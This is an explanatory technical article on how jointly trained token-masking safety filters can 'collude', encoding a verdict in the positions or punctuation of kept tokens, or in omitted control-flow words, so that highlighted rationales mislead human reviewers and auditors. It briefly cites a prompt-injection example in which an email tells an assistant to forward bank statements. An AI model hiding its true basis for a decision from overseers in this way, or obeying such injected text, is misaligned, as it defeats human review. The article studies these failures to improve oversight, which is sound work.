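# Degenerate selection and collusion in learned token-masking safety filters

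## What a masking filter is and what faithful selection requires

A large language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers often put a smaller program, called a safety filter, in front of the model to check each prompt or document for material that could lead to harm. Many filters return one verdict on the whole text. A masking filter instead learns which tokens to keep and which to mask or delete, and a second model then reads only what is left.

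A masking filter uses two neural networks. The selector reads the full text and chooses the mask, a row of ones and zeros with one entry for each token. The predictor reads the masked text and produces a verdict if it is a classifier or a reply if it is a language model. Part of the appeal is that the kept tokens seem to explain the output, since anyone can read the words that reached the predictor. But two networks that train together can learn to encode the verdict in the pattern of the mask, so that the kept words explain nothing. This co-adaptation is called collusion, though it results from optimisation and implies no intent. It produces a degenerate selection, which lets the predictor answer correctly although the kept tokens are not real evidence for the answer. Researchers have documented the problem mainly in sentiment analysis, image classification and synthetic data. The implications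 for safety filters are therefore largely inferred, and they depend on how a given filter trains and what its mask is for.

### Two prompts on their way through a filter

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) compares the prompts "How to kill someone?" and "How to kill a computer process?" to show that a word's danger depends on its context. A hypothetical masking filter would treat them as follows.

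The harmful prompt has five tokens, counting the question mark. The selector gives each a probability of staying, perhaps 0.04, 0.03, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.06, and rounds these to the mask 0 0 1 1 0. A filler then replaces each token marked 0. Depending on the design, the filler is a vector of zeros, a special mask symbol or a full stop. *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes IBProtector, a filter against jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safety training) that uses a full stop by default. The predictor receives two blanks, "kill someone", and another blank, and returns "unsafe". The harmless prompt has seven tokens. With the mask 0 0 1 0 1 1 0, the predictor receives "kill", "computer" and "process" with blanks around them, and returns "safe".

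Suppose instead that the selector had kept only "kill" in both prompts. The predictor would receive the same word in the same position both times, and could distinguish the prompts only by the number of blanks after it, two in one and four in the other. Any difference between its verdicts would therefore depend on the blanks. Because fillers always show where the gaps are, the selector could use the gaps as a private code to pass information to the predictor.

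### The objective the two networks share

The design comes from research on rationale extraction, which trains a model to pick out the part of a text that justifies the model's own prediction. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced it with beer reviews whose writers had rated appearance, smell and palate separately. From a review with five stars for look, the selector should keep a phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", and the predictor should recover the rating from that phrase alone. (Lei and colleagues call the selector a generator and the predictor an encoder. Other papers call the selector an extractor or a rationalizer.) Nobody marked the right phrases for training. The networks had the texts, the ratings and a cost to bring down:

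$$\min_{\theta_s,\theta_p}\sum_{(x,y)}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z\mid x)}\Big[\lVert f(z,x)-y\rVert^2+\lambda_1\sum_t z_t+\lambda_2\sum_t|z_t-z_{t-1}|\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the text, $y$ the true rating, $z$ a mask drawn from the selector's distribution, and $f(z,x)$ the predictor's output on the masked text. The selector has parameters $\theta_s$ and the predictor $\theta_p$. The squared term is the prediction loss; a safety classifier would instead use cross-entropy, the standard loss for categories. The $\lambda_1$ term penalizes every kept token. The $\lambda_2$ term penalizes every switch between keeping and masking, which favours whole phrases over scattered words. In the example above, 0 0 1 1 0 keeps two tokens and switches twice, while 0 1 0 1 0 also keeps two but switches four times. In their rationale experiments, Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to twice $\lambda_1$, so the total penalty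 would be $6\lambda_1$ for the phrase and $10\lambda_1$ for the scattered pair.

Without these penalties, nothing stops the selector from keeping the entire input, which would make the system an ordinary classifier, as Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) point out in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*. Recent versions often aim to keep a fixed share of the text. In *Learn from A Rationalist*, Dai and Goebel (2026) penalise the squared distance between the number of kept tokens and a target, which they set at about 10 per cent for movie reviews.

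The method did well on the beer reviews. The better of its two selectors kept 14 per cent of the words for appearance and 7 per cent each for smell and palate, and reached a precision of 96, 95 and 80 per cent on those aspects. A model that picked words by attention weight reached 81, 88 and 65 per cent. The test was lenient, though, because the annotators had labelled whole sentences, and any kept word, or even a comma, counted as correct if it lay in a sentence about the right aspect. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) adds that a single sentence of clear polarity often covers each aspect in this dataset, which makes the task relatively easy.

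The cost rewards a correct output from a short and fairly continuous selection. It has no term for whether the kept tokens mean anything to a reader, or for the complement, the tokens the selector left out.

### Training through a yes-or-no mask

Training a neural network relies on the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. The training procedure moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. With a yes-or-no mask, small changes to the selector's probabilities usually leave the loss unchanged, so the gradient is zero. For example, if the cutoff is 0.5, raising the probability for "someone" from 0.62 to 0.63 produces the same masked text and the same loss. The loss changes only when a probability crosses the cutoff, where it jumps. Averaging over every possible mask would make the function smooth again, but a text of $n$ tokens has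 $2^n$ masks, which is more than a million for twenty tokens.

Lei and colleagues got around this by sampling. Their procedure, a form of the REINFORCE algorithm, draws a few masks, computes the cost of each, and adjusts the selector so that the cheap masks become more likely. The formula needs only the cost of a sampled mask and the slope of its log-probability, both of which are available:

$$\nabla_{\theta_s}=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z\mid x)}\big[\text{cost}(z)\,\nabla_{\theta_s}\log p(z\mid x)\big]$$

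The estimate is right on average but noisy when it comes from only a few masks, and Lei and colleagues suggest adding variance-reduction techniques.

Relaxation replaces the hard choice during training with one that can take values in between. Bastings and colleagues draw each mask entry from a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, stretch that interval slightly at both ends, and clip whatever falls outside. An entry can then land on exactly 0 or exactly 1, while the values between carry a usable slope. A commoner choice is the Gumbel-Softmax, which Dai and Goebel use. For each token the selector outputs a score for dropping it, $Z_0$, and one for keeping it, $Z_1$. The method adds random noise $G$ to both and computes a soft "keep" value:

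$$S=\frac{\exp((Z_1+G_1)/\tau)}{\exp((Z_0+G_0)/\tau)+\exp((Z_1+G_1)/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how close this value is to 0 or 1. If the noisy score for keeping exceeds the other by 1, then $S$ is about 0.55 at a temperature of 5 and above 0.9999 at a temperature of 0.1. Raising the temperature makes gradients steadier but moves the mask further from binary, so Dai and Goebel start at 5 and lower it to 0.1 during training.

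The straight-through estimator is a cruder method that applies the hard mask on the forward pass, then computes the gradient on the backward pass as if rounding had left its input unchanged. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) traces the idea to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and says the resulting gradient estimate is clearly biased, but has the right sign for a single layer of neurons. *MuProp* (2015) describes the estimator as biased but low in variance. It reports that the estimator works well in practice, most likely because it resembles ordinary backpropagation, but that an unbiased estimator beat it on certain tasks. Dai and Goebel combine the straight-through estimator with the Gumbel-Softmax, rounding $S$ on the forward pass and using its slope on the backward pass. The safety filter IBProtector relies on the straight-through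 estimator because a language model's vocabulary has no fractional tokens.

All these methods estimate the gradient of the same loss. A better estimator may help training reach a low-loss mask sooner or more reliably, but it doesn't change which masks have low loss. No choice of estimator can therefore rule out a private code that has low loss.

### Masks that keep evidence and masks that remove content

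An evidence-keeping mask is supposed to keep the tokens on which the verdict should rest. The beer-review selector and the hypothetical filter that passes on "kill someone" both make masks of this type. A content-removing mask is supposed to delete the harmful or injected tokens and leave everything else alone. CommandSans (Das, Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) makes masks of this second type, deleting instructions addressed to an AI system from emails, web pages and other tool outputs before an AI agent reads them. In one of its training examples, an email asks John to post his application and pay a fee, and a note further down tells his email assistant to forward his bank statements to an outside address. Only the note is labeled for deletion.

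If the mask alone, without any of the words, predicts whether a text is an attack, CommandSans is behaving as intended, because it should leave a clean email whole and remove part of a poisoned one. For a mask meant to keep the evidence, the same finding is a warning that the predictor may also be using the pattern of removed words. The finding doesn't prove this, because unsafe prompts might simply have longer incriminating passages, or have them nearer the end, in which case a faithful mask would also vary with the label.

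The distinction is less clear in practice, because the kind of evidence IBProtector's masks keep depends on the prompt. IBProtector passes on the tokens most likely to be unsafe, so that the protected model can itself recognise the danger, but on a harmless prompt it passes on what the model needs for a normal answer.

### Three ways to train a selector

In joint training, the original arrangement, the selector and predictor update together on one shared loss. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) identifies the main weakness of this arrangement as the predictor's tendency to overfit to the selector's output, which is all it receives during training. Dai and Goebel call this a "chicken and egg" problem, because the selector needs a competent predictor to learn which words matter, and the predictor needs a competent selector to get input worth learning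 from. Collusion in the full sense requires both to update, because they can then settle on a convention that neither could have established alone.

A selector can also train against a frozen model, whose weights no longer change, as IBProtector does with the language model it protects. The frozen model cannot learn a new code, but the selector can still learn to exploit the model's existing reactions to odd inputs. Such inputs will be common because masked text looks unlike the model's training data. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) makes this objection to explanation methods that mask inputs with a default value and feed them to a model trained on complete inputs.

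In the remaining arrangement, the selector learns from token labels, as in CommandSans. A person or another model marks which tokens belong in the selection, and the selector is trained to reproduce those marks. It is not trained on a predictor's loss, so training does not reward it for passing the predictor a code through its choice of tokens. Its errors come from mistakes in the labels or from poor generalisation.

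Islam and Surdeanu's guardrail, LEG, is a hybrid that learns word labels and a safety verdict jointly on a shared encoder. Its classifier can use the whole prompt, so the highlighted words don't limit what it reads. Other hybrids add token labels to the joint loss. In *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked supporting evidence, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) trained Lei and colleagues' model with and without those marks. On the reading-comprehension set MultiRC, removing the marks lowered the prediction score only from 0.655 to 0.648, but the overlap between the kept tokens and the human marks, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.456 to 0.000. On a set of commonsense questions, accuracy went from 0.477 to 0.476 while the overlap fell from 0.331 to zero. DeYoung and colleagues attributed the zeros to sampled-gradient training that had degenerated. None of these datasets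 concerns safety, but the prediction scores alone would not have revealed the collapse.

### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and compactness

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* sets out conditions that a good selection should satisfy, and many later papers use them in some form. $X$ denotes the text, $Y$ the label, $Z$ the mask, $R$ the masked text that the predictor reads, and $R^c$ its complement.

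Sufficiency requires the masked text to predict the label as well as the full text does:

$$p(Y\mid R)=p(Y\mid X)$$

Comprehensiveness requires the leftovers to be clearly worse at it. With $H$ for entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the label, and $h$ for a chosen margin:

$$H(Y\mid R^c)\ \ge\ H(Y\mid R)+h$$

Compactness caps the number of kept tokens and the number of switches:

$$\sum_i Z_i\le s,\qquad \sum_i|Z_i-Z_{i-1}|\le c$$

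The shared objective of Lei and colleagues covers sufficiency, through the prediction loss, and compactness, through the two penalties, but it has no term for comprehensiveness. A selector can therefore meet both conditions by keeping only the first word of every text in one class and only the last word of every text in the other.

For measurement on a trained model, DeYoung and colleagues turn two of the conditions into differences of probability. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted class on the full text, $m(r)$ the probability it gives that class on the kept tokens alone, and $m(x\setminus r)$ the probability once those tokens are gone:

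$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r)$$

Suppose a classifier gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.95 on "How to kill someone?", 0.93 on "kill someone" alone, and 0.10 on the question without those two words. The sufficiency score is the drop in probability when only the selected words are kept, 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02. A low score is good because it means those words are nearly enough to reproduce the original prediction. The comprehensiveness score is the drop when the selected words are removed, 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, and a high score is good because it means the prediction depended on them.

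The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) shows that these scores remain in standard use, but it also raises doubts about whether faithfulness metrics agree with one another, because explanations that score best on one metric can score worst on sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues report the two scores only for models that rank tokens by importance and may still read all of them. They treat models that discard tokens outright as "inherently faithful" and compare their selections only with the human marks. The benchmark therefore did not apply its faithfulness scores to the design that masking filters use, in which a private code can arise.

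### What faithful selection has to mean

They made the usual assumption that a selection is faithful if the highlighted text was provably the predictor's only input. This is the criterion used in the literature that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) examine in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* calls it a "certification of exclusion", meaning that unselected input cannot contribute to the prediction. Dai and Goebel still offer it in 2026 as a guarantee of the design.

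The guarantee covers only the predictor's direct input, not the information available to the selector. The selector processes the whole text before choosing tokens, so its choice can convey information about the rest of the text to the predictor. It can do this through the positions of the tokens it keeps, or through a pattern as slight as keeping commas for one class and full stops for the other. Jacovi and Goldberg call such a selection "faithful, but functionally useless".

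A stricter definition has to shut out the information in the choice. Jethani and colleagues give one. For a particular text $x^{(i)}$ and a set $S$ of kept positions, they require

$$F(y\mid x_S=x_S^{(i)})=F(y\mid x=x^{(i)})$$

where $F$ is the true distribution of texts and labels (or, when the aim is to explain an existing model, that model's own output). This looks like the sufficiency condition, but the two average over different texts. $p(Y\mid R)$ considers only texts for which the selector would have produced this same masked text. $F(y\mid x_S)$ considers every text with these tokens in these positions, whatever the selector would have done with it.

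Suppose a selector keeps the first word of unsafe prompts and the last token of safe ones, so it keeps "How" from "How to kill someone?" Every prompt from which it keeps an opening "How" is unsafe, so sufficiency is perfect. But the selection is not faithful, because the full text is almost certainly unsafe, while the value of the kept word alone implies a probability of perhaps 3%, the share of all prompts beginning with "How" that are unsafe. Keeping "kill someone" would be faithful, or close to it, because most prompts with those words in those positions are unsafe.

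The same test catches a subtler omission. If the selector reduces "How to kill a computer process?" to "kill", it drops the words that change what "kill" means. Tokens that affect how others are interpreted are called control-flow tokens. A sizable share of all prompts with "kill" in third position are harmful, so the equality fails again, even if a jointly trained predictor has learned to output "safe" whenever it receives only "kill".

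A selection is faithful if the values of the kept tokens alone carry the information that the verdict depends on. If the choice of mask reveals more about the label than those values do, the selection is encoding. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) formalises this idea and describes explanations without encoding as having a "what you see is what you get" property. Nobody has direct access to $F$, so checking the equality requires an estimate of $F$. Jethani and colleagues get this estimate from a separate predictor trained on randomly masked text, which cannot have learned the selector's code because it was not trained on the selector's masks.

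Faithfulness is also different from plausibility, which DeYoung and colleagues define as agreement with human judgement. A selector might keep "kill someone" because people expect to see those words, but convey the verdict through the number of blanks, and a reader would find nothing wrong with the highlight.

### Who relies on the mask

The protected language model depends on the mask most directly when it reads the masked prompt instead of the original. If the selector drops the words that make a request dangerous, the model has nothing to refuse, and if it drops the substance of a harmless request, the model answers a different question. A private code between the selector and predictor is also fragile because it works only for the predictor that learned it. If an operator kept the selector but replaced the predictor with a newer model, the new model would receive text in a code it was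 not trained to read.

A human reviewer uses the kept words to judge whether the filter was right to block a prompt, and a user needs them to contest the block. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two possible objections, that the model ignored something important or that the highlighted words do not support the decision. Someone making either objection assumes that the decision came from those words. If it came from the pattern of which words were kept, the reviewer may overturn a correct block because the kept words look absurd, or uphold a wrong one because they look sensible.

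Auditors ask about the whole filter. Islam and Surdeanu expect them to check the reasons behind blocked prompts against an organisation's policies and legal duties. Jacovi and Goldberg note that developers use highlights to separate errors where the model used the wrong part of the text from errors where it used the right part but reached the wrong conclusion. The two kinds of error need different repairs, and a degenerate selection can make one look like the other. An auditor who sees only "How" kept from a prompt about killing someone will conclude that the selector missed the threat, when it actually detected the threat, classified the prompt, and passed on that decision through the position of the word it kept.

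## How the mask can carry the verdict

The selector can encode the label by keeping the first word of a text for one label and the last word for the other. The predictor can then ignore the words and check which end of the text was kept. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* presents this code as a toy case in which the full text always determines the label. In a safety filter, an auditor might find that only "How" was kept from a prompt about killing someone.

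### Codes made of positions and punctuation

The toy scheme satisfies both conditions that joint training rewards. It is sufficient because which end is kept identifies the label with certainty, as the full text does. It is compact because every mask keeps one token and switches once between keeping and masking. Under Lei and colleagues' penalties, the mask 1 0 0 0 0 has a penalty of $3\lambda_1$, against $6\lambda_1$ for the mask that keeps "kill someone". If the predictor is right with either mask, the uninformative one has the lower total loss. The scheme fails only on comprehensiveness, because "kill someone" remains in the complement.

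The selector can also encode the label in the identity of the tokens it keeps. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, describe a selector and predictor that "collude" by keeping a single comma for one class and a single full stop for the other. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* gives nearly the same example for a design in which a classifier first predicts the label from the whole text, and the selector then receives that prediction and looks for words to justify it. Because this selector already has a label, it only needs a way to pass it to the predictor.

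Both papers use the punctuation code as an illustration. The label-aware selector's actual output was less tidy. From a negative beer review containing the words "pretty gross" and "like swamp water", it kept ". looks", "no" and "no". Across the beer reviews, with 10 per cent of the words kept, adding the predicted label raised accuracy from 82.05 to 87.10 per cent, close to the 87.59 per cent of a classifier that read everything. The precision of the kept words fell from 86.14 to 68.37 per cent. A private code would produce this combination of higher accuracy and lower precision, but part of the drop in precision could have another cause. A reviewer who likes a beer's taste may also like its look, so words about taste would predict the rating but count as errors.

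In a further experiment, the selector showed signs of using a code even though it was not given a label. The reviews covered only the beer's appearance, and the training penalised selections with more than three pieces or more than a fifth of the words. Lei and colleagues' model tended to keep colour words, such as "dark-brown/black color" from a positive review. Most appearance reviews open with the colour, so the selector nearly always had a colour word available and could use some colours to signal a good rating and others a bad one. Accuracy was 76.4 per cent, against 82.3 per cent for the full text, which suggests that whatever the networks had learned generalised poorly. The evidence for a code is suggestive at best, since a "washed out yellow" beer may really look worse than a dark brown one.

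Jacovi and Goldberg tested several trained models for codes more directly. They gave a new classifier only the mask, without the words, and asked it to predict the original model's decision. With masks from Lei and colleagues' model, the classifier scored 69.11 per cent on IMDB film reviews, where guessing would score 50 per cent. It scored 41.4 per cent on a four-way news task, against 25 for guessing, but did essentially no better than guessing on a dataset of medical evidence (33.45 against 33.33). In a second test, the new classifier received only the length of the selection and its counts of commas, full stops, capital letters and a few other characters. It recovered 57.83 per cent of the IMDB decisions from the selected text, but only 51.22 per cent from the same features of the full text. The selection had therefore made these features more informative than they were in the original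 reviews. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that these results do not prove that the predictor used the signal.

According to *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, codes are also less likely when the target is a graded score, because a score gives the selector more feedback than a class does. Safe-or-unsafe labels are classes, so a filter trained on them gets less feedback. The paper also notes that a code requires a selector that can guess the label by itself. A selector built on a modern pretrained language model probably meets that requirement more easily than the small recurrent networks in the paper's experiments, though this is an inference about safety filters, not an experimental result.

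### How much information fits in a mask

A choice among $N$ distinguishable options can convey up to $\log_2 N$ bits. If a selector must keep exactly 10 tokens of a 200-token prompt, the number of masks is

$$\binom{200}{10}\approx 2.2\times10^{16},\qquad \log_2\binom{200}{10}\approx 54\ \text{bits}$$

A safe-or-unsafe verdict needs one bit. If only 5 per cent of prompts are unsafe, it needs less than a third of a bit on average, because most verdicts are predictable.

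Stricter limits on the mask shrink this capacity without bringing it anywhere near the size of the verdict:

| Rule for a 200-token prompt | Possible masks | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 10 tokens anywhere | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 54.3 |
| Keep 10 tokens in at most three runs | 4.1 × 10⁷ | 25.3 |
| Keep 10 tokens in a single run | 191 | 7.6 |
| Keep 1 token | 200 | 7.6 |

Even the tightest of these rules leaves more than seven times the capacity needed to carry a verdict. Closing the channel by restricting the mask alone would mean allowing only one mask per prompt length, which would leave the selector with no choice to make.

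These figures assume that the predictor's input shows where the gaps are, as it does when a filler replaces each masked token. A filter that deletes tokens instead removes most of the information about position. This doesn't affect the comma-and-full-stop code, but it makes the first-word code harder to read. A predictor could still learn that "How" usually opens a prompt and a question mark usually closes one.

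The prediction loss cannot separate information in the mask from information in the words. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) makes this precise for images by splitting the class information in a masked picture into a part from the visible features and a part from the mask, with a correction for overlap. For a masked text $R$ whose gaps are visible, the correction is zero, because the mask $Z$ can be read off $R$. What remains, with $I$ for mutual information, is

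$$I(R;Y)=I(Z;Y)+I(R;Y\mid Z)$$

The first term on the right is the information the mask alone gives about the label $Y$, and the second is what the words add once the mask is known. Training on prediction loss rewards the sum, so a selector can move all the information into the first term without increasing that loss, and doing so may reduce the length penalty.

### One kept feature is enough

Jethani and colleagues proved that this reduction in the penalty can determine which solution is optimal in joint training. If the full input determines the label without noise, the number of classes $K$ is no larger than the number of input features $D$, and the penalty increases with every additional feature kept, then the optimal selector keeps at most one feature of each input.

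The proof is a counting argument. The selector reads the whole input, so it can work out the class for itself. It must then transmit one of $K$ messages. The number of masks with at most $n$ kept features is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{D}{i}$$

For $n=1$, there are $D+1$ masks that keep at most $n$ features, so if $K\le D$ the selector can give each of the $K$ classes its own mask. A sufficiently flexible predictor can learn this assignment and predict perfectly. Any solution that keeps more features predicts no better and incurs a larger penalty, so it cannot be optimal.

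With two classes, the condition on $K$ holds for every prompt of two tokens or more. The code that keeps the fewest tokens keeps even fewer than the lemma requires, because one of the masks the lemma counts is empty. A selector could pass nothing from a safe prompt and one arbitrary token from an unsafe one. If 5 per cent of prompts were unsafe, it would keep an average of 0.05 tokens per prompt and make no mistakes. A rule that fixes the share of kept tokens excludes the empty mask but still allows many others, as the table shows.

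Real safety labels are noisy because annotators disagree about borderline requests. A second result from Jethani and colleagues covers this case. The selector can assign each mask to a probability instead of a class. In a 200-token prompt, the 201 masks that keep at most one token can transmit any risk score from 0 to 100 per cent in half-point steps. Allowing a second token raises the number of masks to 20,101.

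Both results describe what an optimal pair of networks could do. To see whether training finds such codes, Jethani and colleagues tested several joint methods on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in 784-pixel images. One method, L2X, keeps a preset number of features. They looked for the smallest selection whose accuracy stayed within five percentage points of the 97.8 per cent achieved by a classifier that saw the full image. L2X needed only one pixel, from which its predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0 per cent of the time.

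One pixel cannot contain that much evidence. Puli and colleagues observe that the chosen pixel was a black one from the background, which looks the same whatever the digit. But its position can encode the digit, because a choice among 784 positions can carry 9.6 bits and identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3. Jethani and colleagues passed the same selections to a separate evaluator, which was trained on randomly masked images and so had not learned the code. Accuracy dropped to 11.4 per cent, close to the roughly 10 per cent expected from random guessing. Because this evaluator was trained with about half the pixels visible, its accuracy might somewhat understate the evidence in a single pixel, but no amount of training would let it identify a digit from one black pixel.

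The other jointly trained methods showed a smaller gap of the same kind. INVASE, which penalises each kept feature and lets the number of kept features vary, fell from 93.1 to 50.3 per cent. A third method, built to use the same optimiser as the paper's proposed method, fell from 92.8 to 56.9 per cent. It encoded some of the 1s and 7s by keeping few pixels or none, as the counting argument allows.

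A two-class test on chest X-rays is closer in form to a safety verdict. The networks had to separate patients with enlarged hearts from healthy ones in a nearly balanced set, where guessing is right about half the time. L2X reached 75.0 per cent accuracy with its own predictor and 54.0 per cent with the evaluator. All these results are on images, so they don't establish how often training a text filter would produce a comparable code.

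### Omitting the tokens that decide what the others mean

Jethani and colleagues' other lemma concerns a selection that looks much more reasonable than a black pixel. They suppose a tree generates the label. Control-flow features at the branches determine which leaf applies, and each leaf computes the label from its own set of features. In their medical example, a patient has chest pain. If the level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, cardiac imaging should inform the estimate of the patient's risk of death. A normal level suggests that the pain has another cause, so a chest X-ray may be more useful.

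Consider two selectors for this problem. One keeps the troponin result together with whichever image matters, and the other keeps only the image. Since each branch leads to a different type of image, the type that arrives tells the predictor which branch the selector took. Both selectors therefore support equally good predictions, but the second keeps fewer features. With $C$ for the control-flow features, $S$ for the leaf features and $R$ now for the length penalty, its advantage in the objective is

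$$\lambda\big[R(|C\cup S|)-R(|S|)\big]>0$$

So the optimum leaves out troponin, even though it matters for every patient. A doctor reading the explanation would see a relevant scan but not why it was relevant.

In synthetic data with eleven inputs, where the sign of the eleventh determined which of the others produced the label, the three jointly trained methods kept the deciding input in 24 to 62 per cent of cases. A faithful selection would always keep it, whereas under the lemma an optimal joint selection never would. Jethani and colleagues attribute the rates above zero to incomplete optimisation in INVASE and, in L2X, to a fixed allowance large enough to include the extra input. Accuracy scores did not reveal the omissions. On the first of the three datasets, INVASE scored 71.3 per cent while omitting the deciding input more than half the time, and REAL-X, which trains its predictor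 separately, scored 70.1 per cent while always keeping it.

The lemma requires each leaf to use a different set of features, and language often breaks that requirement. The word "kill", for example, matters both in the prompt about a person and in the prompt about a computer process. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) removes the requirement by showing that masking a feature can itself pass information to the predictor. The paper studies switch features, which affect the label only through the category they fall into. Suppose a shop sells ice cream only when the temperature reaches 25 degrees. A selector can show the temperature on cold days and mask it on warm ones. The predictor learns that a blank means "warm", so its predictions stay perfect while the selector shows one fewer feature on every warm day. The paper proves that such a selector always achieves a lower joint loss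 than the faithful selector, whatever the number of labels.

The saving is largest when the selector hides the most common category, so a code can achieve an omission rate at least equal to that category's probability. In the synthetic data, positive and negative signs are equally likely, so this rate is at least 50 per cent. Over 20 runs per dataset, INVASE selected the switch about 51 per cent of the time and L2X about 58 per cent. When Ellinson and colleagues added the missing switch to INVASE's selections by hand, the share of important features found rose from between 83 and 90 per cent to at least 99.8 per cent, which shows that almost everything INVASE had missed was the switch.

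Their theorem shows only that such a solution exists. Training may never find it, for instance because it stops at a local minimum. Training may also find something worse than the 50 per cent code. In one set of single runs with slightly correlated inputs, INVASE kept the switch only 5.9 per cent of the time.

In a safety prompt, the verdict often depends on a phrase about purpose. Suppose a user asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix and adds either "so I can store them apart" or "so I can hurt my flatmate". A faithful selection needs the purpose in both cases. A jointly trained selector could keep "chemicals" and "dangerous" in both but show the purpose only when it is innocent. The predictor would learn to treat a masked purpose as a sign of harm, and a reviewer of the blocked prompt would see those two words but not the threat. If most people who ask have an innocent purpose,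 the selector can keep fewer tokens on average by masking the innocent purpose and showing the harmful one. A reviewer of an approved prompt would then see the same two words without the reason for approving it.

### Encoding as a conditional dependence

A black pixel, a stray comma and a missing troponin result have something in common, and Puli and colleagues give it a formal definition. Let $v$ be a set of positions, $x_v$ the tokens at those positions, and $E_v$ an indicator that equals 1 when the selector chooses exactly $v$ and 0 otherwise. The selection is encoding if, for some selections that occur with positive probability,

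$$y\not\perp E_v\mid x_v=a$$

The symbol $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". The condition concerns all texts that have the tokens $a$ at the positions $v$, whether or not the selector would keep those tokens. If learning that the selector chose those positions changes the probability of the label, the choice contains information about the label that the tokens do not.

The selector that keeps only "How" from the prompt about killing someone easily meets the definition. The word alone made "unsafe" perhaps 3 per cent likely. The probability rises to 100 per cent if we also know that the selector chose that word, and falls to zero if we know that it chose something else.

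Puli and colleagues show that the definition is equivalent to two conditions that are easier to check by eye. The selector's choice must not be fully predictable from the kept tokens, and it must provide information about the label beyond what those tokens provide. A fixed keyword rule that keeps only "kill someone" whenever those words appear in a given place fails the first condition, because the words reveal the choice. A selector that picks positions at random fails the second, because its choices are unpredictable but unrelated to the label.

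Neither of those selectors encodes, but that doesn't necessarily make them good. A selector that keeps only the first word of every prompt doesn't encode either, and its selections are nearly worthless as evidence. The absence of encoding guarantees only that any information the selection carries about the label comes from the tokens it shows.

Under this definition, a mask can also predict the label without encoding it. In an example from *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. Any mask that fits the object reveals the answer, but so do the object's pixels, since they occupy the same positions. Once the pixels are known, the choice of mask adds no information about the label, so the mask predicts the label perfectly without encoding it.

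Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions*, derived necessary and sufficient conditions for guaranteeing that a selection leaks no extra information. They showed that existing methods, which also fare poorly under other formalisations, did not meet these conditions, and proposed a method that does.

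### Three kinds of encoding in safety prompts

In position-based encoding, the location of the kept tokens reveals the label. Puli and colleagues imagine an explanation of a pneumonia diagnosis that shows the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when it is not. The first-word code and the MNIST pixel are also examples, as would be a filter that kept more than half of every unsafe prompt and less than half of every safe one. A human reader has a fair chance of noticing the simpler versions, because the kept tokens look absurd.

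Prediction-based encoding is harder to spot. The selector first makes a decision from the full text, then keeps the token that, on its own, most strongly suggests that decision. In one of Puli and colleagues' examples, a reviewer had a terrible day and saw a film that was "not great". The selector classifies the review as negative based on "not great" but keeps "terrible", which describes the day, because that word is generally the stronger sign of a bad review.

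A similar prompt for a safety filter might read "My boss is killing me with deadlines, so write a fake invoice for work I never did." The user is asking for help with fraud. A selector could detect this from "fake invoice" and still keep "killing", because that word on its own is more closely associated with unsafe prompts. The predictor correctly returns "unsafe", but a reviewer sees a figure of speech and may well overturn the block. Many prompts containing "killing" are harmless, so the word alone would justify only modest suspicion. The rest of the predictor's confidence comes from the selector's choice of that word.

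Jacovi and Goldberg describe a more troubling variant, which they call the dominant selector. Their fictional film review praises a history of Iran but is "disappointed" that the film is so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it classifies the review as negative on that basis but keeps the word "disappointed". It does this because it was also trained to imitate human explanations, and people avoid giving a country's name as a reason. A safety filter with the same fault might treat a question about how the Iranian army stored its weapons in 1980 as unsafe because of the nationality, and keep only "weapons". Someone contesting the block would argue about weapons and never learn that the nationality had decided the case. No published result shows a safety filter doing this. It would require both training data in which the nationality correlated with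 the label and a selector with some incentive to keep a more acceptable word.

Puli and colleagues call the omission of control-flow features marginal encoding. They illustrate the size of its effect with three fair coin flips. The third flip decides which of the other two matters, and the label matches the one that matters 90 per cent of the time. A selector that shows only the relevant flip encodes the third in its choice. If the first flip is 1, the label has a 70 per cent chance of being 1 based on that value alone. The chance rises to 90 per cent if we also know that the selector chose to show the first flip, and falls to 50 per cent if we know only that it chose the second instead.

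Suppose a prompt describes two tasks, a birthday poem and a threatening letter, and ends with either "write only the first" or "write only the second". The selector could keep "birthday poem" in the first case and "threatening letter" in the second, and omit the final sentence both times. The verdicts would be right and the highlights would look sensible. But "threatening letter" appears in both prompts, and only the omitted sentence shows whether the user wants it written. A predictor that received "threatening letter" from a differently trained selector could not tell whether the user had asked for the letter.

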